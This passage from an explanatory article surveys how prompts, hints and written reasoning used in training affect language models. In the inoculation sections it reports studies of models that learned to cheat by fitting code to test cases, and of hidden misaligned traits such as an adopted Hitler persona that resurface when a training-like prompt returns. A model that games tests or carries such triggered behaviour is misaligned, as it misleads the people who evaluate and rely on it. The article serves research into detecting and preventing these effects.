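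In 8 of the 14 combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and caused a high rate of harm, a pattern Wang and colleagues call context-induced degradation. In the other six, the prompt either still helped or made little difference. Where it still helped, the student seems to have absorbed only part of it. The table shows two examples of degradation, one where the prompt still helped, and one where it made little difference.

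| Task and student | Before training, no prompt | Before training, with prompt | After training, no prompt | After training, with prompt | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3 4B | 5.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| Harmful content, Qwen3 8B | 79.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 5.5% |

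The medical prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 13 points before training but lowered it by almost 10 points afterward. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the distillation loss, which does not constrain the student's answers when the prompt is present.

Some of the harm figures probably include changes caused by chance. On the medical and harmful-content tasks, the researchers always took the student's most likely next token, so any change in an answer came from the prompt. In the games and mathematics, they sampled answers at random, so a student could win a game once and lose it the next time from identical input. For the smaller mathematics student, harm was 15.9%, but accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.6%, so about as many answers improved as got worse. The 11-point drop in Sokoban wins is harder to explain by chance.

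The prompts also varied in quality. The Sokoban advice included a five-move solution to "the board shown", which would be wrong for many other boards and may have misled a student that could already play. Qwen3 8B's medical prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant", which gave the student almost nothing to absorb, so its stability isn't very informative.

### Training the two versions to agree

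An obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried this on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training and recovered only gradually. They suggest that the student's outputs with and without the prompt can each be close to the teacher's but far from each other. For example, the refund teacher described earlier opens half its refusals with "Sorry" and half with "Unfortunately". A student might nearly always write "Sorry" without the prompt and "Unfortunately" with it. Each version would have a reverse KL divergence of 0.58 from the teacher, but the divergence between the two versions would be 3.64.

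The researchers' own method, No-Context Anchoring, penalizes that disagreement directly. With S for the student's probabilities, x for the question and c for the prompt, the loss is

total loss = distillation loss + β × KL( S(· | x) ‖ S(· | x, c) )

The weight β was 0.5 in most experiments. The added term treats the unprompted probabilities as a fixed target, so training pulls the prompted answers toward the unprompted ones. On average, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most the square root of half the divergence in this term, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points.

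Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction was 7.2 percentage points. For Llama on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy was about 75% with or without the prompt. But on FrozenLake, the prompt had still been helping the smaller student, and anchoring taught that student to make less use of its good advice. Harm rose from 5.6% to 13.3%, and wins with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. The researchers trained each student only once, so some of the smaller differences may not be reliable.

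They also compared activations on 16 Sokoban boards, running the same answer through the network with and without the prompt. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the untrained model, the similarity dropped from the middle layers onward. Ordinary distillation reduced this drop, and anchoring kept the similarity above roughly 0.997 in every layer. The agreement therefore extended to the internal activations as well as the output probabilities, although similar activations don't show which rule the student is using.

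### Passing the test by ignoring the prompt

A refund student that only counts days would pass this test. Its rule agrees with the 30-day limit in the prompt, so restoring the prompt would not change its behavior, even though it doesn't consider the supplier. A student that ignores all instructions would also get a perfect score, because the restored prompt would have no effect on it.

Good performance without the prompt doesn't show that a student model learned the prompt's content either. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, students improved at mathematics even when the teacher's context contained wrong solutions. A student that improves and stays stable when the context returns may have learned something quite different from what the context contained.

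In *SKILLC* (2026), an agent practiced simulated household tasks, such as heating or cleaning objects, with and without written skill instructions. At the start of training, it succeeded on fewer than 50% of the harder tasks with the instructions and did noticeably worse without them. This gap typically closed after 100 to 120 of the 180 training steps, and the two success rates then stayed close together. The paper concludes that the agent had internalized the task knowledge and hadn't merely learned to avoid using the instructions. The agent's strong performance without instructions supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the agent learned the reasons in the instructions or some other way of doing the tasks.

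*Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) trains models to follow policies, including rules about which software tool to call, and then removes the policies from the prompt. When the original tool policy was restored, the paper's best method scored 66.8, compared with 21.5 for the untrained model given the same policy. The paper also has a stricter test, "Policy Override", in which the prompt contains altered rules that the model should follow instead of the ones it learned.

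In the refund case, the shop could tell the student that the limit is now 60 days and show it an order from day 45. If the student still refuses the refund, it has probably been ignoring its instructions. If it approves the refund, it can still follow instructions, but the shop doesn't learn which rule it uses without them.

Failing the original test is also ambiguous. Llama's accuracy on medical questions without the prompt was 15 points higher than before training, so training had clearly helped, even though something went wrong when the prompt returned.

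### Asking for bad behavior during training

In context distillation, the student never sees the prompt, and developers hope that its effect will stay. Inoculation prompting instead trains the student with a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait. Developers then remove the prompt and hope that the trait disappears too.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and carried them over to ordinary chat questions. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. Tested without that sentence, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

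The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose an English-speaking model gives the next Spanish word a probability of 1%. The cross-entropy loss on that word is about 4.6, so training strongly pushes the model toward Spanish. With the instruction to speak Spanish, the model might give the word a probability of 95%. The loss is then only about 0.05, so most of the remaining training pressure is to learn the capitals.

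Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a small model new associations, training it to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used those sentences as inoculation prompts. The Bob prompt worked about as well against Spanish as the explicit request had, while the Alice prompt had a weaker effect against capitals.

The method also works on more harmful traits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on code that cheats by fitting its answers to the test cases. When the training prompts told the models to cheat, the models wrote genuine solutions once that instruction was removed. Prompts that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training generally gave better protection, as the surprise explanation predicts, though the correlation was noisy.

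### Traits that wait for their prompt

The model may instead have learned the trait and tied it to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalization, meaning that a trait appears much more strongly when some pattern from training is present. Almost any fixed pattern might have this effect, whether or not it is an instruction to show the trait.

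The article repeats and extends seven earlier experiments using prompts unrelated to the training data, such as a fact about honey. In several of them, models trained with an irrelevant prompt also showed less of the unwanted traits without it. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too. Replacing them with thousands of rephrasings restored it, but usually restored some of the unwanted trait as well. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over better. The article concludes that conditionalization explains part of the published results, though how much can't be determined, and that inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well.

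In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The questions for those 90 answers all included a request for an unusual format. After normal training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that request. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost nothing in most training runs. But when the researchers put the sentence back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation.

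Other sentences also triggered the behavior, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between runs, from 0% to 90% for the request to be funny. With a different inoculation prompt, only sentences very similar to that prompt triggered the behavior.

The persona is a useful case because nothing in the prompt mentions Hitler. Many other experiments use the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which is itself a request for bad behavior, so an untrained model might also misbehave when given it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tried harmless prompts too. Models trained on insecure code with the malicious prompt gave some misaligned answers under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model didn't, and neither did models trained on secure code, so the behavior must have come from training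 on insecure code.

If an unwanted behavior doesn't appear without the training prompt, that is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it. Removing the prompt can also hide useful learning. If the refund shop had kept its policy in the training input and removed it afterward, the student might seem to have learned nothing about refunds when it had learned to apply the policy only when the text was there.

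Researchers have started to look for these conditional traits inside the network. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two small Qwen models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, with the malicious prompt in every example. The smaller model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. The researchers then tried many other prompts and recorded the activations just before the model began to answer.

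Prompts that brought back more of the bad behavior also brought the model's activations closer to their average during training. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both measures put the prompts in the same order, was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity in wording between each prompt and the training prompt had lower correlations with the behavior, 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on a trained habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations and slightly negative for wording. These results fit the idea that the trait remains in the network and switches on when the activations resemble those from training. But Kwon and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the behavior changed, so they haven't shown that the activations cause it.

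### When a training prompt helps learning carry over

Training with a prompt doesn't always make the learned behavior depend on it. *AutoMaster* (2026) fine-tuned student models on a teacher's work, either keeping or deleting the skill instructions that had guided the teacher. When tested without the instructions, students that had trained with them did better than students that hadn't. The teacher's reasoning often referred to the instructions, and the paper suggests that seeing them helped the student learn when each action applies. The agent study by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, suggested the opposite.

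How prompts are paired with examples may matter more than whether a prompt is present. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that standard inoculation puts the same prompt on every example. The data then contain no evidence that the wanted trait should appear without the prompt, or that the unwanted one should be absent under other prompts. The refund data also lacked these contrasting cases.

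Their remedy needs some clean examples, which show only the wanted trait. In their main experiments, these made up 5% of the data and were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training. They paired the clean examples with ordinary, unrelated and contradictory prompts, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. Across five pairs of traits, unwanted behavior under prompts that didn't ask for it fell to about the level of models trained only on clean examples. The original inoculation prompt still brought the unwanted trait back.

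In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a removable set of weights. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. The basic version left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting but also lost more of the wanted trait.

In one experiment, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model couldn't produce on request, so a prompt asking for the cipher didn't keep the model from learning it. With the removable adapter in place, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no normally spelled French.

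## Do hints during training leave a model dependent on them?

Developers use solutions and hints in training in two ways. They can show a solution to a teacher model and train the student to imitate the teacher, so the student never sees the solution. Or they can put hints in the student's own prompt while it practices and remove them later. Only a student that practiced with hints can come to rely on them in the way the guidance hypothesis describes for people. But a student that imitates a teacher that has seen the solution can pick up habits that make sense only for someone who already knows the answer.

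### Imitating a teacher that has seen the solution

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied these habits in mathematics using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that writes a long stretch of thinking and then a short write-up. They picked 100 problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and had it try them again with different amounts of help in the prompt.

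They ranked the types of help by how much information each carries about an ideal correct response. With x for the problem, c for the help, y for the response and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, this is

information = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c)

No help gives the model no information about the answer, and the full solution, including its thinking, gives the most. The write-up alone can't give more than the full solution because it is part of it, and the model's own rewrite can't because rewriting a text adds no new information about the answer. The rewrite came out ahead of the write-up in the results, but this argument doesn't show which of the two contains more information.

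| Help in the prompt | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Model's rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The words of doubt are ten common markers, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". Their rate fell from about 14 per thousand tokens with no help to fewer than 5 with the full solution, so their number did not drop only because the responses were shorter.

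This could have been a harmless change of style. To find out, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model on 800 correct responses each. The model had written one set unaided, using about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other with the full solution in view, using about 2,000. The researchers tested both copies on two years of the AIME, a hard American school math competition, and on two easier sets of problems.

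| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| After unguided responses | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| After solution-guided responses | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

The guided set contained much less text, but that wouldn't explain why the model ended up far below where it started. The trouble is that a correct response can depend on information that doesn't appear in the problem. Suppose a problem has three promising first steps and only one of them works. A solver without the solution tries one, notices that it isn't working, and goes back. A teacher that has read the solution takes the right step at once, so its text never shows how to recover from a wrong one. The student learns to commit just as quickly but can't tell which step is right. If it guesses, it picks a wrong step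 two times in three, and it has lost the habit of going back. This privileged information is unsafe by the robotics test described earlier, because the student can't reconstruct it from what it sees.

### When the student writes its own text

On-policy distillation can lower a model's accuracy even though the student trains on its own responses. Kim and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers on practice problems. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's AIME 2024 accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. On-policy distillation from a teacher with the full solution lowered accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy also fell, but by less, when the teacher had only the write-up.

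The student's doubt disappears because of how the teacher scores its tokens. On average, the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token was 0.076. It was up to 6.8 times as high at "Hmm" and up to 3.8 times as high at "wait", so the loss most strongly discouraged the words the student used to begin reconsidering. The student's probabilities also became more concentrated on single tokens throughout its responses, so it was more certain as well as less likely to write that it was unsure. Updating the teacher along with the student made this worse, because the student's greater confidence carried over to the teacher.

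Training scores didn't always reveal a decline in test accuracy. With Qwen3 8B in thinking mode, reinforcement learning and distillation from the write-up reached similar training scores, but the distilled student's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling.

Kim and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten markers of doubt, even in correct responses, to test whether losing these words causes the damage. Responses became shorter and accuracy dropped, though by less than under distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from writing about doubt less or from acting on it less. A model trained not to write "check" or "alternatively" may also check less and try fewer alternatives.

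Asking the teacher to sound less certain didn't solve the problem. When prompted to work from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, the teacher used 31.4 words of doubt per response, up from 8.8, but the student still lost much of its accuracy. Doubt added on request probably doesn't appear at the points where an uninformed solver would go wrong.

### Why narrow tasks hide the damage

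Earlier work found that the same kind of distillation raised accuracy in chemistry while shortening responses. Hao and colleagues also saw gains in mathematics when the teacher had solutions, so the method doesn't always do harm. Kim and colleagues think the variety of the tasks matters. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same six types. A student trained on hundreds of reactions to balance has little need to reconsider its approach. A coding set that also showed gains used the same 131 problems for both training and testing. The mathematics set, by contrast, had 14,000 different problems, and the test problems came from other sources.

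They tested this explanation by training Qwen3 8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, distillation quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses to as little as an eighth of their former length. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning even in training. On the outside tests the order was reversed, and distillation did the most damage to the students trained on the fewest problems. This evidence comes from mathematics, so it is an extrapolation to say that the chemistry students would fail on unfamiliar kinds of chemistry.

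### Canceling the change in style

A teacher that has read a wrong solution also becomes brief and confident. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, use this to separate what the teacher knows from how it writes. They score each token of the student's response with two copies of the teacher, one that has seen a correct solution and one that has seen an incorrect one:

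signal = ½ × ln( probability given the correct solution / probability given the incorrect solution )

Training makes a token more likely when its signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 10% and both teachers give it 2%. Ordinary distillation would make "Wait" less likely, because its signal is ln(0.02/0.10), or about −1.6. In the contrastive version, the signal is zero because the two teachers' probabilities cancel. If the next step of the correct solution has a probability of 80% under one teacher and 10% under the other, its signal is about +1.0, so the student still learns which step is right.

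Baumann and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 4B with its thinking mode off. Ordinary distillation improved training accuracy but left the average score on six outside mathematics tests roughly unchanged. The contrastive version improved both, and responses grew only gradually. When training only pushed the student away from an informed teacher, the model switched into its built-in thinking mode, which raised accuracy for a while, but then its responses reached the length limit and accuracy collapsed.

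The flat result also qualifies the earlier one, because a model that rarely voices doubt has less to lose. Kim and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3 8B with thinking off dropped only slightly on AIME 2024, from 25% to 23%. A simpler remedy is to give the teacher less information. Baumann and colleagues cite work by Harne and colleagues in which hints and general skills changed the teacher's style less than full solutions did, but also gave the student less to learn from.

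### Why a model might need hints to practice

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares the attempts within each group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

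Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance of a useful, mixed group. With a success rate p and G independent attempts, it is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When a model makes eight attempts at a problem, the group contains both successes and failures only 7.7% of the time if its success rate is 1%, but more than 99% of the time if its success rate is 50%. The best hint for practice therefore lets the model succeed about half the time, and a hint that gives away the solution is as useless to the algorithm as no hint.

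This matters more for some models than others. In ordinary training, Llama 3.2 3B failed every attempt at 40.2% of its training problems, compared with 1.3% for the stronger Qwen3 4B. Liao and colleagues had each model write its own hints from a reference solution and gave it those hints only when every unaided attempt had failed. The hints lowered Llama's share of unsolved problems to 30.0% and raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 21.9% to 23.9%.

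The hint stays in the prompt while the algorithm adjusts the weights, so training directly strengthens good answers to the problem with its hint. Any benefit without the hint has to come from weights that the two situations share. A more direct method would be to let the model write its attempt with the hint, delete the hint, and then train the model to give the same response to the bare problem. Liao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 4B, and average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint stayed in the prompt during training. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the prompt that produced the response and the prompt used to train on it. Another possible reason, suggested by the results on solution-guided text, is that the response relies on steps the model could not have found by itself.

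### Schedules for taking hints away

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures disappear with practice. After that, the model gets hints on any problem where all its attempts fail. The first hints name a concept or formula, the next outline a plan, and the last give a concrete calculation step. Each hint is revealed in small pieces, and the hints stop as soon as the model succeeds. The successful attempt then replaces one of the failed attempts in the group. Hints for a problem end when the model solves it unaided, rather than on a fixed schedule.

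A simpler approach is to remove hints on a fixed schedule. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PieceHint, in which a stronger model splits each reference solution into pieces and scores them by difficulty and importance. The student starts with more pieces on harder problems. Each time a problem has come up a set number of times, the system removes its least valuable remaining piece, whether or not the student has improved.

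In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a teacher model, GPT-5.5, to control the help a student model receives. Every ten training steps, the teacher reads the student's recent attempts and writes general strategies for each class of task, such as a reminder to look for the second object in a household task that needs two. Before using a new strategy, the system tests the student on held-out tasks with no strategy, the current one and the proposed one. The teacher is instructed to begin withdrawing help once the student's unaided success rate passes 50%. The system shows a strategy in at most half of the practice groups, so that the student regularly works without one.

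All three papers include an experiment with fewer limits on help. In these experiments, Scaf-GRPO gave hints from the first step, PieceHint never withdrew them, and AutoScaffold showed the strategies every time. All scores below are from tests without hints. The papers use different tasks and models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and test | No hints in training | Limits loosened | Full method |
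|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO, seven mathematics and science tests | 45.2% | about 46.2% | 50.9% |
| PieceHint, six mathematics tests | – | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| AutoScaffold, simulated household tasks | 86.7% | 86.0% | 93.9% |

With too much help, these students mostly lost the benefit of hints, but they could still solve problems without them. The AutoScaffold student that always saw the strategies completed 86% of tasks without them, about the same as a student that had never had any. PieceHint's model scored 55.5% before training and gained more than five points even with permanent hints. However, both students also practiced without help, because PieceHint gives no hints on the easiest problems and AutoScaffold's teacher leaves some classes of task without a strategy.

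Choosing suitable hints also mattered more than withdrawing them. In PieceHint, withdrawing the hints raised the score by 1.8 points, while replacing the selected pieces with the first half of the solution lowered it by 6.1. In AutoScaffold, success fell to 78.6% with a fixed set of published strategies and to 79.8% without the check on held-out tasks, both well below the result of training with no strategies at all.

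Hints don't have to be phased out completely either. In mathematics, AutoScaffold's teacher controlled how much of each reference solution the student saw. The average share rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 steps and was still 26.7% at the end of training. Tested without hints, the student scored 62.4%, compared with 60.4% for a model that had trained for much longer without any.

In a more controlled test, the researchers took students partway through training on the household tasks and trained copies of each for 20 more steps with the teacher's new strategies, the old ones or none. The new strategies gave the highest success at every starting point they tried, which supports adjusting help to the learner.

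The evidence for Scaf-GRPO is weaker than its original results suggest. When Liao and colleagues ran it on their problems, with hints from GPT-5.2, it scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below plain GRPO on the mathematics average for all three models they tried. These gaps are so small that the hints probably made no difference. The original experiments had used training sets weighted toward hard problems, where hints can help more. Some of the original gains also rest on few questions. For example, the rise on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 43.3% is four more problems out of 30.

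### What success without hints can establish

A test without hints is the right way to detect dependence, and AutoScaffold includes one in training. But passing such a test doesn't show that the student learned the reasoning in the hint. The refund student could practice with the hint "check whether the supplier will pay", ignore it, earn every reward by counting days, and still pass a test without the hint on orders from the same months.

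Scaf-GRPO presents "graduations" as evidence that the model internalized skills. These are problems that the model first solved only with a hint and later solved alone. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 2,670 graduations in 300 steps, while a model trained without hints went from total failure to success on 1,123 problems. However, the two counts measure different events, and a model can solve a problem alone using a method that wasn't in the hint.

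The same researchers report that a 7B model scored 37.3% on a graduate-level science test after training with hints, compared with 32.3% after plain GRPO. Simple memorization of the mathematics solutions is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But another method, which mixes a stronger model's complete solutions into training, also led to a score of 37.3%, so the gain isn't specific to gradual hints.

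In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a student with supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. During training, the student reads a teacher's reasoning about which passages or tables are relevant to a question, but is scored only on its final answer. At test time, it has no access to the teacher's reasoning and writes its own. The researchers say their results don't prove that the student internalized the teacher's procedure.

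The teacher's reasoning often states the answer. For tables, the student is given the complete reasoning, which typically ends with the ranking it has to produce, so during training it could succeed by copying that ranking. For passages, the researchers removed sentences that gave a verdict, but only in the first half of the reasoning.

The students nevertheless ranked well on their own. On four sets of table questions from outside the training data, Qwen3 8B averaged 90.5 out of 100 with this method, 87.5 after imitating the teacher's full reasoning, and 85.0 after training on answers alone. The advantage over answers alone comes largely from one set, on airline tables, where the gap was 17.8 points. On the other three, it was between 0.5 and 2.0 points. Some of the advantage over full imitation arose because students trained that way failed more often to produce a readable ranking. In exploratory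 tests on mathematics, full imitation did better than this method.

The untrained model already averaged 84.2 on those four sets, so the student had most of its unaided ability before it saw any of the teacher's reasoning. The six points it gained could reflect better use of skills it already had. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the score measures the student's performance after the help is removed.

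A sharper test would vary what a hint contains while keeping its effect on practice the same. PieceHint varied the content, and pieces chosen for their importance led to a score of 62.6%, compared with 58.7% for random pieces, but the important pieces probably also produced more successful attempts to learn from. Researchers could compare two hints that each raise success on a problem from 1% to 50%, one by naming the principle and the other by supplying an intermediate number. If the model trained with the named principle did better on new problems that need the principle in an unfamiliar form, and no better on other problems, the principle would have carried over.

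## Can written reasoning steps become hidden computation?

Written reasoning steps are a convenient scaffold to study because a developer can remove them from training one token at a time. Small networks trained this way have multiplied long numbers correctly without writing any steps, and researchers have partly worked out how one of them does it.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer can write an intermediate result and read it back later, or pass the result from one layer to the next before writing anything. It can write as many tokens as a problem requires, but it has a fixed number of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers.

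### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to move a chain of thought from the text into the layers. They started with a teacher model that writes out its steps. Each of its layers produces activations for each token, so a 12-layer teacher writing 12 tokens produces a 12-by-12 grid. The researchers kept only the diagonal: the first layer's activations at the first token, the second layer's at the second, and so on. For longer chains they took evenly spaced tokens, so each higher layer still corresponded to a later point in the written reasoning.

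The researchers first trained a student model to answer questions with the teacher's diagonal activations inserted in place of its own. Because the teacher would not be available when the system was used, they then trained a second network, the emulator, to predict those activations from the question alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the two together on the answers.

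The 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96% accuracy on multiplying two five-digit numbers, compared with 2% when trained on answers alone. GPT-2 Small reached only 10%. The researchers suggested that GPT-2 Small might have too few layers for the calculation, but a later method raised its accuracy to 95%.

In the last stage of training, the system became more accurate once it was free to depart from the teacher's reasoning. The researchers tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At first, they could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps, and GPT-2 Medium answered 9.4% of the validation problems correctly. After the emulator and student were trained together, it answered 21.9%, but the translations no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%.

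### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

In 2024 Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced all this with a simpler method called Stepwise Internalization. It starts with a model that writes every step, then deletes tokens from the beginning of the steps as training continues. The digits run backward, with the units first, which makes the steps easier for the model to predict. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408:

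| Stage | What the model writes after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

At stage 0, the model can find the tens digit of the answer by adding the 4 and the 6 it has already written. They make 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. By stage 3 the 4 is gone, and the model has to work out the tens digit of 12 × 4 without writing it. At stage 6 it has to do the whole calculation internally.

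If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps, y is the answer, and s is the number of deleted tokens, the loss is

loss = −log P( zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x )

The number of deleted tokens grows on a fixed schedule:

s(t) = Δ × t / T, rounded down

Here t is the number of weight updates so far, T is the number of updates in one pass through the training data, and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass, which was 8 for multiplication. The steps for a nine-digit multiplication take 246 tokens, so deleting them all takes about 31 passes. Deng and colleagues compare each stage to a small context distillation, since the model has to give the same answer with one fewer token to read.

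Each deletion makes the loss jump because the model has never trained with that token missing. The researchers softened the jump with "removal smoothing", which deletes a random number of extra tokens, o, with probability proportional to exp(−4o). About 2% of the time, o is above zero and the model trains with fewer reasoning tokens than the schedule requires, so the next stage isn't entirely new.

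They also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The optimizer keeps a running record of recent gradients, which measure how the loss responds to each weight, and uses it to calculate how far to move the weights. After a deletion, this record comes from a task the model is no longer doing, so the researchers erased it.

GPT-2 Small gave these results on multiplication:

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Hidden-state distillation (2023) | Stepwise Internalization (2024) | Writes out its steps |
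|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | – | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | – | 99% | 100% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model was 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its steps. It couldn't internalize all the steps for 11-digit numbers, but a version that still wrote some of them got more than 70% of the answers right and was four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

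The gains on GSM8K were smaller. With this method, Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, scored 51% without written steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. The 51% was a record at the time for a model using no intermediate steps. GPT-4 scored 44% when it had to answer directly. For Phi-3, another small model, the method raised the score only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with written steps. The same curriculum has failed on competition mathematics.

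### Deleting too fast, or from the wrong end

The researchers tested each part of the method on seven-digit multiplication. Even with the full method, accuracy fell to zero at one point before recovering. Without removal smoothing, it collapsed after about 50 deleted tokens and never fully recovered. Without the optimizer resets, it collapsed after about 100. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 also failed.

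Success depended partly on the random seed. In two nine-digit runs that differed only in their seed, the model learned to multiply without written steps in one but not the other. The schedule gradually removes the steps regardless of how well the model performs. Deng and colleagues suggest tying it to the loss instead.

Deleting steps from the end worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Learning through Internalization* with networks that add up a list of numbers, where the total returns to zero after a fixed maximum, as on a clock. In one comparison of three such tasks, deleting from the beginning worked about a third of the time and deleting from the end never worked.

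There are two conjectured explanations. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last steps are harder to absorb because they depend on all the earlier ones, and a model that has just written those has only a few tokens left to finish the calculation. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the location of the hidden work matters. When steps are removed from the beginning, the model always does this work right after the question, whereas removing them from the end changes the location at every stage, so the model has to keep relearning where to do it.

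Gradual deletion may not be essential. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained on a random mixture of examples with full, shortened or no steps, using a token to indicate how long each answer should be. Many of these runs produced a single model that could either answer directly or write out its steps. Models did seem to need some exposure to the steps, since training on final answers alone failed on these tasks.

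### The running sum behind each digit

A model could multiply correctly in many ways. To find out how one does it, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained the smallest transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers through Stepwise Internalization. It had two layers, each with four attention heads, which are components that copy information to the current token from selected earlier ones.

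This network got all 1,000 test products right. A network of the same design given ordinary training on questions and answers got under 1% right, even with more than four times as many passes through the data, and a 12-layer version did no better.

After the steps are removed, both networks train on the same text. The difference between them must come from the earlier stages, so training on the written steps changed the weights in a way that training on the answers alone did not.

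The network probably didn't memorize the products, because it trained on only 80,800 problems and there are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Random digits also separate right rules from wrong ones much better than the refund data did, since a rule that ignored a carry, for example, would soon give a wrong answer.

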